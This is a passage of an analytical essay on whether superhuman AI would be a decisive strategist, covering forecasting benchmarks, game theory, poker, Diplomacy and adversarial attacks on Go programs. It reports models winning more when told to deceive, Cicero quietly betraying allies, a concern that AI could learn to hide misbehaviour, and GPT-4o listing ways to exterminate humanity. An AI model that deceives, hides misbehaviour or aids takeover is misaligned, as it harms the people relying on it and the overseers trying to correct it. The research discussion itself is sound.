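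In 2014, the management researcher Markus Fitza tested how much of the apparent effect of CEOs on firm performance could be due to chance. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2015) reports that he created sets of imaginary firms whose performance depended entirely on chance, analysed them in the same way as real firms, and compared the results. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of performance was a CEO effect clearly distinguishable from luck. Quigley and Graffin replied that he had overstated the role of chance. They pointed to adjusted R-squared, a statistic that corrects for the fact that adding variables makes a model seem to explain more. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that more advanced methods did not change his conclusion.

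A newer study, *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of this dispute by testing predictions. It covered 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. The researchers trained models on some of the data and tested whether information about the chief executive improved predictions for the rest. This information made no substantial difference, and nearly a hundred variations of the models gave consistent results.

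These findings suggest that an airline's choice of chief executive is a poor predictor of its profits. They are weaker evidence about premise 1, because all these studies compare chief executives with each other. Differences between airline pilots probably explain very little of the variation in arrival times, but replacing a pilot with a passenger would have a very large effect. Similarly, if chief executives all have about the same strategic skill, differences between them will explain little of the variation in profits, even if a much better strategist would transform a firm.

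### Beyond the human range

Nobody knows how far the relation between ability and success continues, because the evidence conflicts even near the top of the human range. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

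In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) looked for the same pattern in Finland and did not find it. There, the relation between ability and earnings becomes steeper near the top, and 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest possible test score. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differed. Earnings are also a poor measure of strategic skill, since a surgeon can earn a lot without competing against an opponent's strategy.

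Extending the line to a superhuman system gives odd results. With the assumed slope of 0.3, an AI system 20 standard deviations above the human average in cognitive ability would be six standard deviations above average in strategic skill. About one person in a billion reaches that level, so the system would match roughly the best eight people alive. But "20 standard deviations" has no clear meaning here. Test scores of this kind show where a person stands among other people, and on a bell curve the smartest of eight billion people would be only a little over six standard deviations above average.

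The slope might also change. It could flatten if something other than ability held strategists back, such as missing information or unforeseeable events. Or it could steepen, because a machine might do things that no Swedish executive could, such as keeping track of every contract, route and union agreement at once. A machine's mix of abilities could also differ from a human's. Its makers could try to improve its patience, judgement of people and reasoning together, whereas a board has to choose from existing candidates. So neither Barak and Edelman nor their opponents can use the Swedish figures to show whether more ability would keep helping.

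### How an AI system could learn strategy

Whether an AI system becomes a good strategist will depend partly on how it can practise. Barak and Edelman expect it to learn relatively little on the job and think it will probably have most of its basic abilities before it starts work. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while an AI system might train on a trillion, which would take the worker 500,000 years. (Their essay says 5 million, which looks like a slip.)

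In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Learning this way is hard when the only reward comes at the end of a long series of steps. Suppose an airline's expansion takes 50 steps, and each has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, such as a lender pulling out or a regulator refusing permission. The chance of getting through all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of attempts end without a reward, so the system learns very little from them. With 100 steps, only about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds.

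Barak and Edelman say that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning, succeeded partly because the rules of chess allow few moves at any point. It could also return to an earlier position and try a different move. But nobody can refight a war or rerun a price war with one fare changed, and each attempt takes years and a great deal of money. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* adds a concern that a system trained very quickly would have to learn about people without interacting with them.

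These problems are real, but the calculation depends heavily on the 10% chance of a dead end at each step. If the chance is only 1%, about 60% of 50-step attempts reach a reward. Modest improvements at each step can therefore make a long plan far more likely to work, provided the steps fail for reasons that skill can fix. A system can learn to read a contract, estimate demand and draft an offer as separate short tasks, with quick feedback on each, before practising them together, rather than starting with random actions. However, practising short tasks may not teach the system which plan to choose, and a company that expands into the wrong market loses money even if it carries out the plan perfectly.

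Human records can help a language model choose plans, because it starts with accounts of thousands of campaigns, mergers and bankruptcies, far more than any general or manager could live through. But these accounts don't show what would have happened if the losing side had acted differently. People also disagree about which strategies worked. Barak and Edelman mention Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as someone whose success or failure is hard to judge even in hindsight.

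A simulator can replay events, so a simulated airline can go through the same recession a million times with different fares each time. But a system trained this way learns to win in the simulator, which may be wrong about the things that matter, such as how long a union will stay on strike. In *self-play*, a system practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This works very well for chess, where the rules are complete and are the same for a copy as for a person. In business, copies might settle into habits that no human rival shares, so a system that had bargained only with itself could badly misread a human negotiator.

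A system can also learn about people by working with them. Christiano imagines one that writes software for a company, with training that includes running its code and seeing what users say in the first hour. It could come to understand users very well from this quick feedback while knowing no more than a person, or even less, about the business as a whole. The feedback could also come to cover longer periods. If a company found out months later that some of the system's work had gone wrong, it could add those cases to the training. (Christiano's own concern was that a system might learn from them to hide its misbehaviour for longer.)

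### Whether gains on general tests carry over

So far, models that score better on general tests have not reliably been better at strategy. In Allen and McDonald's business-school simulation, newer models did worse than older ones, which is hard to explain if general ability carries over smoothly to strategy. Chen and colleagues simulated a 500-day start-up, a closer test of long tasks, and a program with no general ability beat every model. However, the more recent Claude Opus 5 did best in Andon Labs' vending business.

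These results suggest that strategic skill doesn't come automatically with high test scores. They don't show that AI systems can't become good at strategy, because a model can fail a 500-day task for reasons other than poor strategy. For example, it might choose a sensible plan and then lose track of its own decisions. Better memory or record-keeping could fix that quite quickly, whereas fixing poor judgement about what rivals will do might take a different kind of practice.

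The relation between general ability and strategic skill could also change from one generation of models to the next, because it depends on what AI companies train their models to do. Coding and maths are convenient to train on because a program can often check the answer in minutes, so scores in those subjects can rise quickly while strategy lags behind. If a company then trained its next model on thousands of business simulations, the model might do much better at them without becoming more generally capable. A fairer test would be to enter many models in a competitive game that none had practised, with live opponents and delayed results, and compare their rankings with their scores on general tests.

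## How far ahead better reasoning can see

An airline that orders aircraft this year will probably still be flying them in the 2040s. A chief executive who had learned every lesson of business history might still order the wrong ones, because nobody knows where people will want to fly by then or what fuel will cost. If nobody *can* know, a superhuman system will choose no better than a good human manager, and premise 2 fails for that decision.

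Barak and Edelman think many of the decisions that leaders make are like this. They claim that processing more information helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. A large computer model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than any simple rule does. Its errors grow with the length of the forecast, until it does no better than the average for the time of year. Past that point, even the best forecasters can only use that average. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of economic forecasting, and they expect it to be true of companies and countries, which involve many people who affect one another and are each hard to predict.

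If they are right, elaborate plans full of moves and counter-moves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", will do little good outside games.

### Errors that double

Forecasts of this kind stop being useful after some time because of *sensitivity to initial conditions*, which means that two situations that look almost identical today can become very different. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. If the first measurement is off by *e*, the forecast is off by 2*e* after two days, 4*e* after four, and *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days. The forecast is useless once the error reaches some size *E*, which takes 2 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

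Suppose instruments become a thousand times more precise. A thousand is about 2^10, so the error has to double ten more times before it reaches *E*, which takes twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty days. Seeing a whole year further ahead would require instruments about 10^55 times more precise, which is not feasible. Real weather forecasts become random about 15 days out, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

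But the result depends on the doubling time. If errors in an airline's estimate of demand doubled every two years, the same thousandfold improvement would let it forecast twenty years further ahead. Nobody knows the doubling time for a war or a price war, and it must differ from question to question. It is fairly easy to estimate the number of 40-year-olds in 2045, because nearly all of them are alive now, but hard to predict whether baggage handlers will be on strike in a particular week of 2029.

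The baseline can also be useful. An airline can't predict which mornings next winter will be foggy, but it can look up roughly how many there usually are and keep enough spare crew.

Barak and Edelman don't mean that companies are chaotic in the full mathematical sense, and they call their graph of error against horizon a cartoon. They claim only that AI would have no strong advantage in long-range strategy. One reader of their essay objected that they would have to show that every long-range strategy fails, since an AI system needs only one that works. That asks for more than their claim requires, but the objection is partly right, because a mostly unpredictable future can still have predictable parts, and a good strategist would look for those.

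Even where a limit exists, people may be well short of it. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, looked at *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is five times as far, or 240 more days. A machine that improved on superforecasters by the same multiple would forecast as reliably 1,500 days ahead, while one that improved by the same number of days would do so 540 days ahead. But the limit might be 310 days, in which case the machine would gain almost nothing.

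### Where there is room to improve

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted by Barak and Edelman, advises superforecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb gets close to the answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where no method beats guessing. Effort helps most on the questions in between, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". For an airline, the number of passengers next Christmas Eve is close to clocklike, and the price of fuel in 2045 is cloud-like. A rival's prices next summer are probably in the Goldilocks zone.

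The zone can widen. In Barak and Edelman's own weather data, forecasts got significantly better as technology improved, even though accuracy still falls off sharply at longer horizons. So a better forecaster may be able to answer a question that is cloud-like for today's forecasters.

Forecasting is only part of running an airline. Grace gives three more general reasons why a task may lack headroom. People may already get close to the best possible result, as when they solve a Rubik's cube or extract the calories from fuel. They may already have most of the value, as with her fork. Or doing better may quickly become intractable, as with the weather and with mathematical problems for which computer scientists know limits on how well any machine can do.

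Grace expects plenty of room to improve on human performance where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have predicted that machines would far outdo people at arithmetic, because people can hold only a few digits in mind and nothing about arithmetic requires that limit. Grace suspects that she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics. She also expects plenty of room for improvement where theory shows that the best possible performance is far beyond anything seen so far, and where doing a job twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time.

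An airline has tasks of all these kinds. After a storm, its staff have a few hours to match hundreds of aircraft with thousands of crew members, and they use shortcuts to do it. A faster thinker could save a lot of money there. It might barely improve the safety card in the seat pocket or the guess about fuel in 2045. Barak and Edelman would expect this pattern, since the storm is over by the next day. But the value of faster thinking depends on more than the time horizon. A faster thinker could also help choose among a thousand possible route networks, which takes more thought than any human team can finish, even though the results take years to arrive.

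### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting tournaments are the most direct evidence on whether people are already near the limit. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that for politics they are. They wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They meant this particularly of teams, and especially of teams with simple automated tools. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error", which remains because the events are partly random, and that human forecasters are essentially at that limit already. (They say the same of persuading people to act against their own interests.)

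Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction is a little loose, because they don't know how much to allow for small human faults such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) The prediction is still definite enough to test, though it would not be refuted if AI only tied with human forecasters or beat them on questions about oil prices. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

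ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A program generates half of its questions, which are about the future values of public data such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often concern one-off events that call for judgement. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. In a preliminary ranking that uses only the data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

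"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system the test gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance would often produce a gap at least that large between two equally good forecasters. The test could easily have missed a small real difference in either direction. The human forecasts were also two years old, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns that its statistical method for adjusting for the two-year difference becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complained that the comparison was unfair.

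Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, points out in *The Copier Line* that the market questions came with the market's own price, which is already a good forecast made by a crowd. On the benchmark's scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved a little on the crowd's forecast. However, none of the 527 entries clearly beat the price after a correction for running so many tests.

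Dominus also found that half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100. In Tetlock's terms, these questions are nearly "clocklike", or predictable, so it is hard for any forecaster to do much better than the others.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a fairer comparison, because people and AI bots answer the same questions there in the same season. A team of ten professional forecasters with excellent records competes against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest of early 2026, which had 99 shared questions on subjects including elections, geopolitics, business and sport, all resolving between January and May. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half.

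If an event happens, the bots' score on that question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), so a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the average scores per question, including the summer results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
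| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave 80% to something that happened and the bots gave it 65%, the bots would score −20. They would score −1.25 if they gave it 79%. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither of the last two. Individual professionals still did well. In the summer, Wilson reports, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

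On 5 September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal open tournament, for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, how far an outbreak of hantavirus would spread, and how much Brent crude oil would cost. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning.

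The Cup is a weaker test of the human limit than it sounds, because anyone can enter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but only 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A single Cup also involves a lot of luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still held at the end of 2026, but only barely. The best AI systems had matched the best humans, and no result showed them meaningfully ahead on political questions. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but hasn't found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposes waiting to see whether the bots keep improving once they reach the top human level. If they stop there, perhaps people are near the limit. If they keep improving, they may surpass people in other skills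 too. He thinks the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

There is already some reason to doubt that the limit is so close. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, lists some of the bots' mistakes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). They can't open some web pages that people can read, they are sometimes overconfident, and they sometimes misapply probability. If bots with faults like these can tie with the best humans, the same bots without the faults should do at least slightly better. De Neufville thinks their great advantage is speed rather than judgement. In half an hour a bot can do research that would take him a week, and one of Preseen's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

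### Questions that take years to answer

None of this tests political forecasts made many years ahead. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months. The superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, so none of their questions that had resolved by the summer of 2026 took more than about two years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check.

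Alexander tried one long-range question anyway, asking how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Two AI systems answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. He found this agreement encouraging, but Barak and Edelman would also expect it if everyone had fallen back on the same baseline. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, which will eventually allow a proper comparison.

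Tournaments also don't test how well forecasters can predict the effects of a decision, which strategists need to do. An airline, for example, wants to know what would happen if it cut its fares by a fifth. And a bot's correct guess on Metaculus doesn't change the price of oil, but an airline's correct guess about a rival's fares might lead the rival to change them.

### Acting without a long forecast

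Barak and Edelman's argument is about prediction, but a strategist doesn't always need to predict far ahead. An airline can order ten aircraft with an option on forty more. It can open a route, watch the bookings for six weeks, and close it if they are poor. At each step it only has to predict as far as the next decision. A system that notices a change within the hour, when human managers would find it in the monthly report, gains from its speed even if neither can predict the distant future.

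This reply mostly holds when the opponent adapts. A rival who keeps changing its plans makes long forecasts even less useful, so quick correction becomes more valuable. But the rival can correct its own course too, and it can send false signals, for example by cutting fares for a month to scare the airline off a route. The bigger weakness is that some decisions, such as invading a country, can't be tried for a few weeks and then undone.

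It can also be easier to steer a chaotic system than to forecast it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall a minute from now, but a child can keep it upright by moving a hand. Suppose errors double every two days, and someone measures the system that often, to within *e*, and pushes it back by whatever deviation they find. Each push leaves an error of at most *e*, which grows to at most 2*e* before the next one. The system stays within 2*e* of the target for as long as they keep pushing, while a forecast from the same measurements would fail within weeks.

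People can't steer the weather like this, but a large company can sometimes steer a market by buying a supplier or persuading a regulator to adopt its standard. Steering holds up much less well than correction against an opponent, however, because the opponent can steer too. Small pushes are no longer enough if somebody else is pushing the other way, and then a lot depends on who is stronger. Intelligence helps in finding the places where a small push has a large effect, but a rival who notices will start pushing there too.

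A third possibility is to choose a plan that works in most futures. An airline that can't forecast the price of fuel can agree a fixed price with a supplier for the next year, keep plenty of cash, and buy aircraft that suit both busy and quiet routes. It will usually make less money than an airline that guessed right, but it will outlast those that guessed wrong. A machine that could check a plan against a million imagined futures might be very good at this, if those futures were realistic.

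An opponent, unlike nature, looks for the flaw in a plan. If a defence works against 95 of 100 possible attacks, it will stop 95% of attacks chosen at random, but a good attacker will choose one of the other five. The safe course against such an opponent is to pick the plan whose worst result is as good as possible. This can survive any amount of adaptation, but it limits the cleverer side's advantage because the other side can do it too. For example, someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random will break even on average against a superintelligence. Wars and markets are too complicated for anyone to work out the safest plan, so the cleverer side may still gain an advantage by getting closer to it.

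Finally, a strategist may only have to be slightly less wrong than a rival. If every airline forecasts next summer's demand badly, the one whose forecast is slightly better will have more of its aircraft in the right places. This works only for questions inside the Goldilocks zone, because forecasters who are all on the same baseline are equally wrong. The advantage also lasts only until the rival catches up. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. He told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by as much again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

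## When a small advantage in skill decides a contest

An airline whose forecasts are slightly more accurate than its rivals' has an advantage, but it may still lose. Under Premise 3, better decisions lead to wins despite chance and unequal resources. The simplest test is a contest between two airlines with the same money, aircraft and staff, but one better managed than the other.

Extra skill often brings diminishing returns. Once a bridge can carry ten times the traffic that will ever cross it, a better engineer adds very little. Grace points out that only relative performance counts in a contest, so returns need not diminish as long as the opponent keeps competing. If most passengers on a route buy the cheapest ticket, an airline that can afford to charge one euro less than its rival may fill its aircraft while the rival's fly half empty.

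But the winner's gains are limited. If only 1,000 people a day want to fly between two cities, an airline cannot sell more than 1,000 seats a day on that route, however intelligent its decisions are. The other side can also adapt. Grace imagines that if advertisements became much better, the public would soon become much better at ignoring them.

### From a gap in skill to a result

In chess, the Elo formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player rated *D* points above the opponent:

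expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating lead (*D*) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The first 400 points of rating lead add 0.41 to the expected score, and the next 400 add only 0.08. So returns diminish against an opponent whose skill stays the same. They stay high only if the opponent keeps improving too, which is why Grace adds that condition. Because ratings are calculated from past results, we can't use the formula to predict how many points a given gain in intelligence would add.

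Chance reduces how much a lead in skill raises a player's expected score. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, estimate that poker contains about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip decided three out of four games. Under that rule, a chess player with a 400-point lead would score 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.60. Even a player who won every real game would score only 0.625. Someone who saw only the results would estimate the 400-point player's lead at about 70 points.

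Luck also affects results in markets and battles. An airline can set every fare correctly and still lose a year's profit because a volcanic eruption closes the airspace, and a general can lose a battle because fog hid the enemy. The better side still makes better decisions, but because of luck, fewer of the results depend on them.

Chance also makes skill hard to see. *PokerSkill* (2026) notes that one poker hand can swing by hundreds of big blinds (the big blind is a compulsory bet), so raw results are unreliable until the players have played tens of thousands of hands. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in its test against human professionals, but according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a method called AIVAT showed that it was superhuman. AIVAT estimates how much each lucky or unlucky event changed a player's expected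 winnings and subtracts that amount. Researchers can do this for poker because they know every card in the deck. Nobody can make the same correction for a war, so a superb strategist might look mediocre for an entire career.

### How small edges add up

Luck matters less when the same two sides meet many times. Suppose two players have 50 units each and stake one unit per round until one of them has everything. The better player wins each round with probability *p* = 0.52 and loses with probability *q* = 0.48.

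Let P(*i*) be the better player's chance of ending up with everything when holding *i* units. After one round the player has either *i* + 1 or *i* − 1 units, so

P(*i*) = *p* P(*i* + 1) + *q* P(*i* − 1).

Rearranging this gives

P(*i* + 1) − P(*i*) = (*q*/*p*) × [P(*i*) − P(*i* − 1)].

Each extra unit therefore raises the chance of winning by *q*/*p* times as much as the unit before it did. A player with nothing has lost, so P(0) = 0, and a player with all *N* units has won, so P(*N*) = 1. Adding up the steps gives the *gambler's ruin* formula:

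P(*i*) = (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*i*) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)^*N*)

Here *q*/*p* is about 0.923. If the better player starts with 50 of the 100 units, they win everything about 98% of the time, even though a 52% chance of winning each round is a barely noticeable edge. If they start with only 5 units, they do so about 33% of the time, and usually go broke before their edge can add up over enough rounds. That is still much better than the 5% chance a player with no edge would have from the same start.

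The result depends on three assumptions: the rounds are independent, the edge stays constant, and the loser learns nothing. The contest between players with 50 units each also lasts about 1,200 rounds on average, so two airlines that fought one price war a year would need over a millennium. If the players staked ten units at a time, the better one would win only about 60% of the time, and if they staked everything at once, 52%. The more skilful side is therefore better off with many small contests, and the less skilful side with one big gamble. A small edge can add up over the thousands of fares an airline sets each day, but a government that invades its neighbour may get only one chance to use its edge.

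Whether the weaker player learns makes an even bigger difference. In 50 rounds, an edge of this size earns the better player two units on average. If the weaker player has by then copied everything that gave the better player an advantage, the rest of the contest is fair, and the better player's chance of taking everything falls from 98% to about 52%. Business rivals often copy each other. But early success, whether from skill or luck, can also make later success easier, since an airline that wins a busy route has more money to compete for the next one.

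### Contests with a ceiling

In some games, no amount of skill helps against a competent opponent. A player who chooses at random in rock, paper, scissors, for example, breaks even on average against anyone, even a superintelligence.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a value *v* (the *minimax theorem*). One player can play so that they win at least *v* on average, and the other can play so that they lose no more than *v* on average. In rock, paper, scissors, *v* is zero.

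The guarantee is useful only to players who can find the safe strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, every move is acceptable, and the only mistake is to choose one too often. Poker also allows a worse kind of mistake, a choice that loses money even against an opponent who plays perfectly and doesn't try to exploit it. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) say in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that these mistakes are very hard to avoid in complex games. A program that plays close to the safe strategy can therefore beat people without adapting to them.

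GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, has built such a program. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues reported how general language models did against it over 5,000 hands each. After adjustment for luck, the best model lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, and the older GPT-4 lost 136. Folding every hand lost about 65. Strong human professionals win about 5 per hundred hands in their usual games. The models sometimes misread the suits of their own cards and were predictable. One of the best re-raised an opening bet only with its best hands, so an alert opponent could infer what it was holding. General models had improved greatly in under three years but were still far behind a program built for the game.

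The minimax guarantee also applies only to two players with opposed interests. If there are three, two can join forces against the third, who may then lose even with perfect play. Most airlines have several rivals, as well as suppliers and governments to deal with.

### Hidden information

Generals and managers, unlike chess players, have to act on incomplete information. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four professionals in a 20-day match, although many people had long expected hidden information and bluffing to protect human players. The professionals even had an unusual chance to learn how the program played. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes its co-creator Noam Brown, who says the researchers gave them a log of all the program's cards at the end of each day. Normally a player sees perhaps a third of the hands that reach the final comparison.

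Poker players eventually learned from the program Libratus, which sometimes bet about $10,000 into a $100 pot. Players had associated such bets with beginners, but high-stakes professionals now make them more often and train with poker programs.

Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, was harder for AI than poker because it hides much more information. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Such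 a large margin was unheard of among top players. Good Stratego players have to randomise a lot, so weaker players normally win more often than they would in chess.

The online game Generals.io is closer to war in some ways. Two players spread their armies across a map, and each can see only as far as the squares next to their own territory. Each captured square eventually produces more troops, so a small early mistake can decide the game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, which means they still won 26% and 36% of their games against it.

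These games reward planning, deception and good timing, all of which matter in war and business. But in the games, both sides have similar forces, clear rules and an agreed way to win. Most importantly, a computer can play them very fast. Straka and colleagues' simulator plays over 40 million turns a second. Sokota and colleagues say their success brings practical AI within reach for strategic problems that have fast, accurate simulators, but nobody has such a simulator for an airline's next ten years.

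### Allies who can change their minds

In the board game Diplomacy, players also have allies. Seven players compete for control of Europe as it was before the First World War. Each turn they negotiate in private, then write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. Their promises aren't binding. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays the full game, and Diplodocus, which plays a version without talking.

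In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through its moves on the board, but it was still poor at deceiving and persuading people, which the best human players do very well.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues how the two programs won. Playing as Germany, Diplodocus built fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. This usually worked because most French players didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. Zijlstra suspects he would do better on average if he copied the opening, but he dislikes risking a loss in a game he might have won.

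His caution makes more sense in business than in Diplomacy, because a big enough loss can end a company, as when an airline goes bankrupt. A program that plays thousands of games of Diplomacy can lose one badly and start another, so it should maximise its average result.

Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans. When it was about to attack an ally, it stopped writing to them. If it had only annoyed the ally, it would often apologise the next turn for not having seen the message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same person. Few people have time to notice the pattern in a single game, but an airline that treated its suppliers this way for ten years would become known for it.

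Negotiation may also shrink the lead of a better planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested two general language models as France against the same weaker opponents. Without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. One pair of models, both now old, can't establish a rule, but the effect is plausible because allies might do some of the weaker player's planning or gang up on whoever is ahead.

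In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a four-player game of conquest and private deals. People won 41.5% of their games against three AI opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, which is not a significant difference, and a mixed group of stronger and weaker models won 22%. The people were students and staff at one university with no special training. They promised to send troops to an opponent in about one deal in 16, while the mixed group made more than one such promise for every three deals. When the researchers told the models to be more deceptive, their win rate rose from 22% to 33%. So the models seem to have done worse partly because they were too helpful, which a company could change much more easily than poor planning.

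### Beating a stronger player

A program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that a worse player can use. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more an opponent who knows it perfectly could win against it than they would if both sides played perfectly. Playing rock, paper, scissors at random has an exploitability of zero. Go is too complicated for anyone to play perfectly, so every Go program must be exploitable to some degree. But people had assumed that the strongest programs' weaknesses would be hard to find.

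In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then fail to protect them. The adversary was otherwise bad at Go and lost to amateurs. Human experts later learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

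The adversary did have one big advantage. It could practise as many times as needed against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three fixes. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the trick to its training. This stopped the original adversary, but a retrained one won 56% of its games even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the last defender at the same depth of search, after about a quarter as much training. Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to a version of the same trick.

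The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time, but only 4% of the time when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Blocking any particular known attack was also easy. The researchers think a program might become robust if it trained against a much larger collection of attacks, or if it kept learning while under attack.

Niemeijer and the poker professionals also looked for weaknesses and didn't find enough of them, but they had only weeks, while a computer can search through millions of games. The Go results are therefore most relevant to a firm whose rivals can get a copy of its AI system. If an airline is run by an AI model that anyone can rent, a competitor could rent the same model and practise price wars against it repeatedly. A system kept private and updated weekly would be much harder to exploit.

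### The flaws that both sides can see

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Part of its online supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, explains why people shouldn't expect to outwit such a system. If the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible opponent looks for what they have missed. Likewise, if you can see a flaw in a much smarter opponent's plan, the opponent can probably see it too. Film villains often miss such flaws. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. The supplement reports that GPT-4o, when asked for better methods, promptly listed several.

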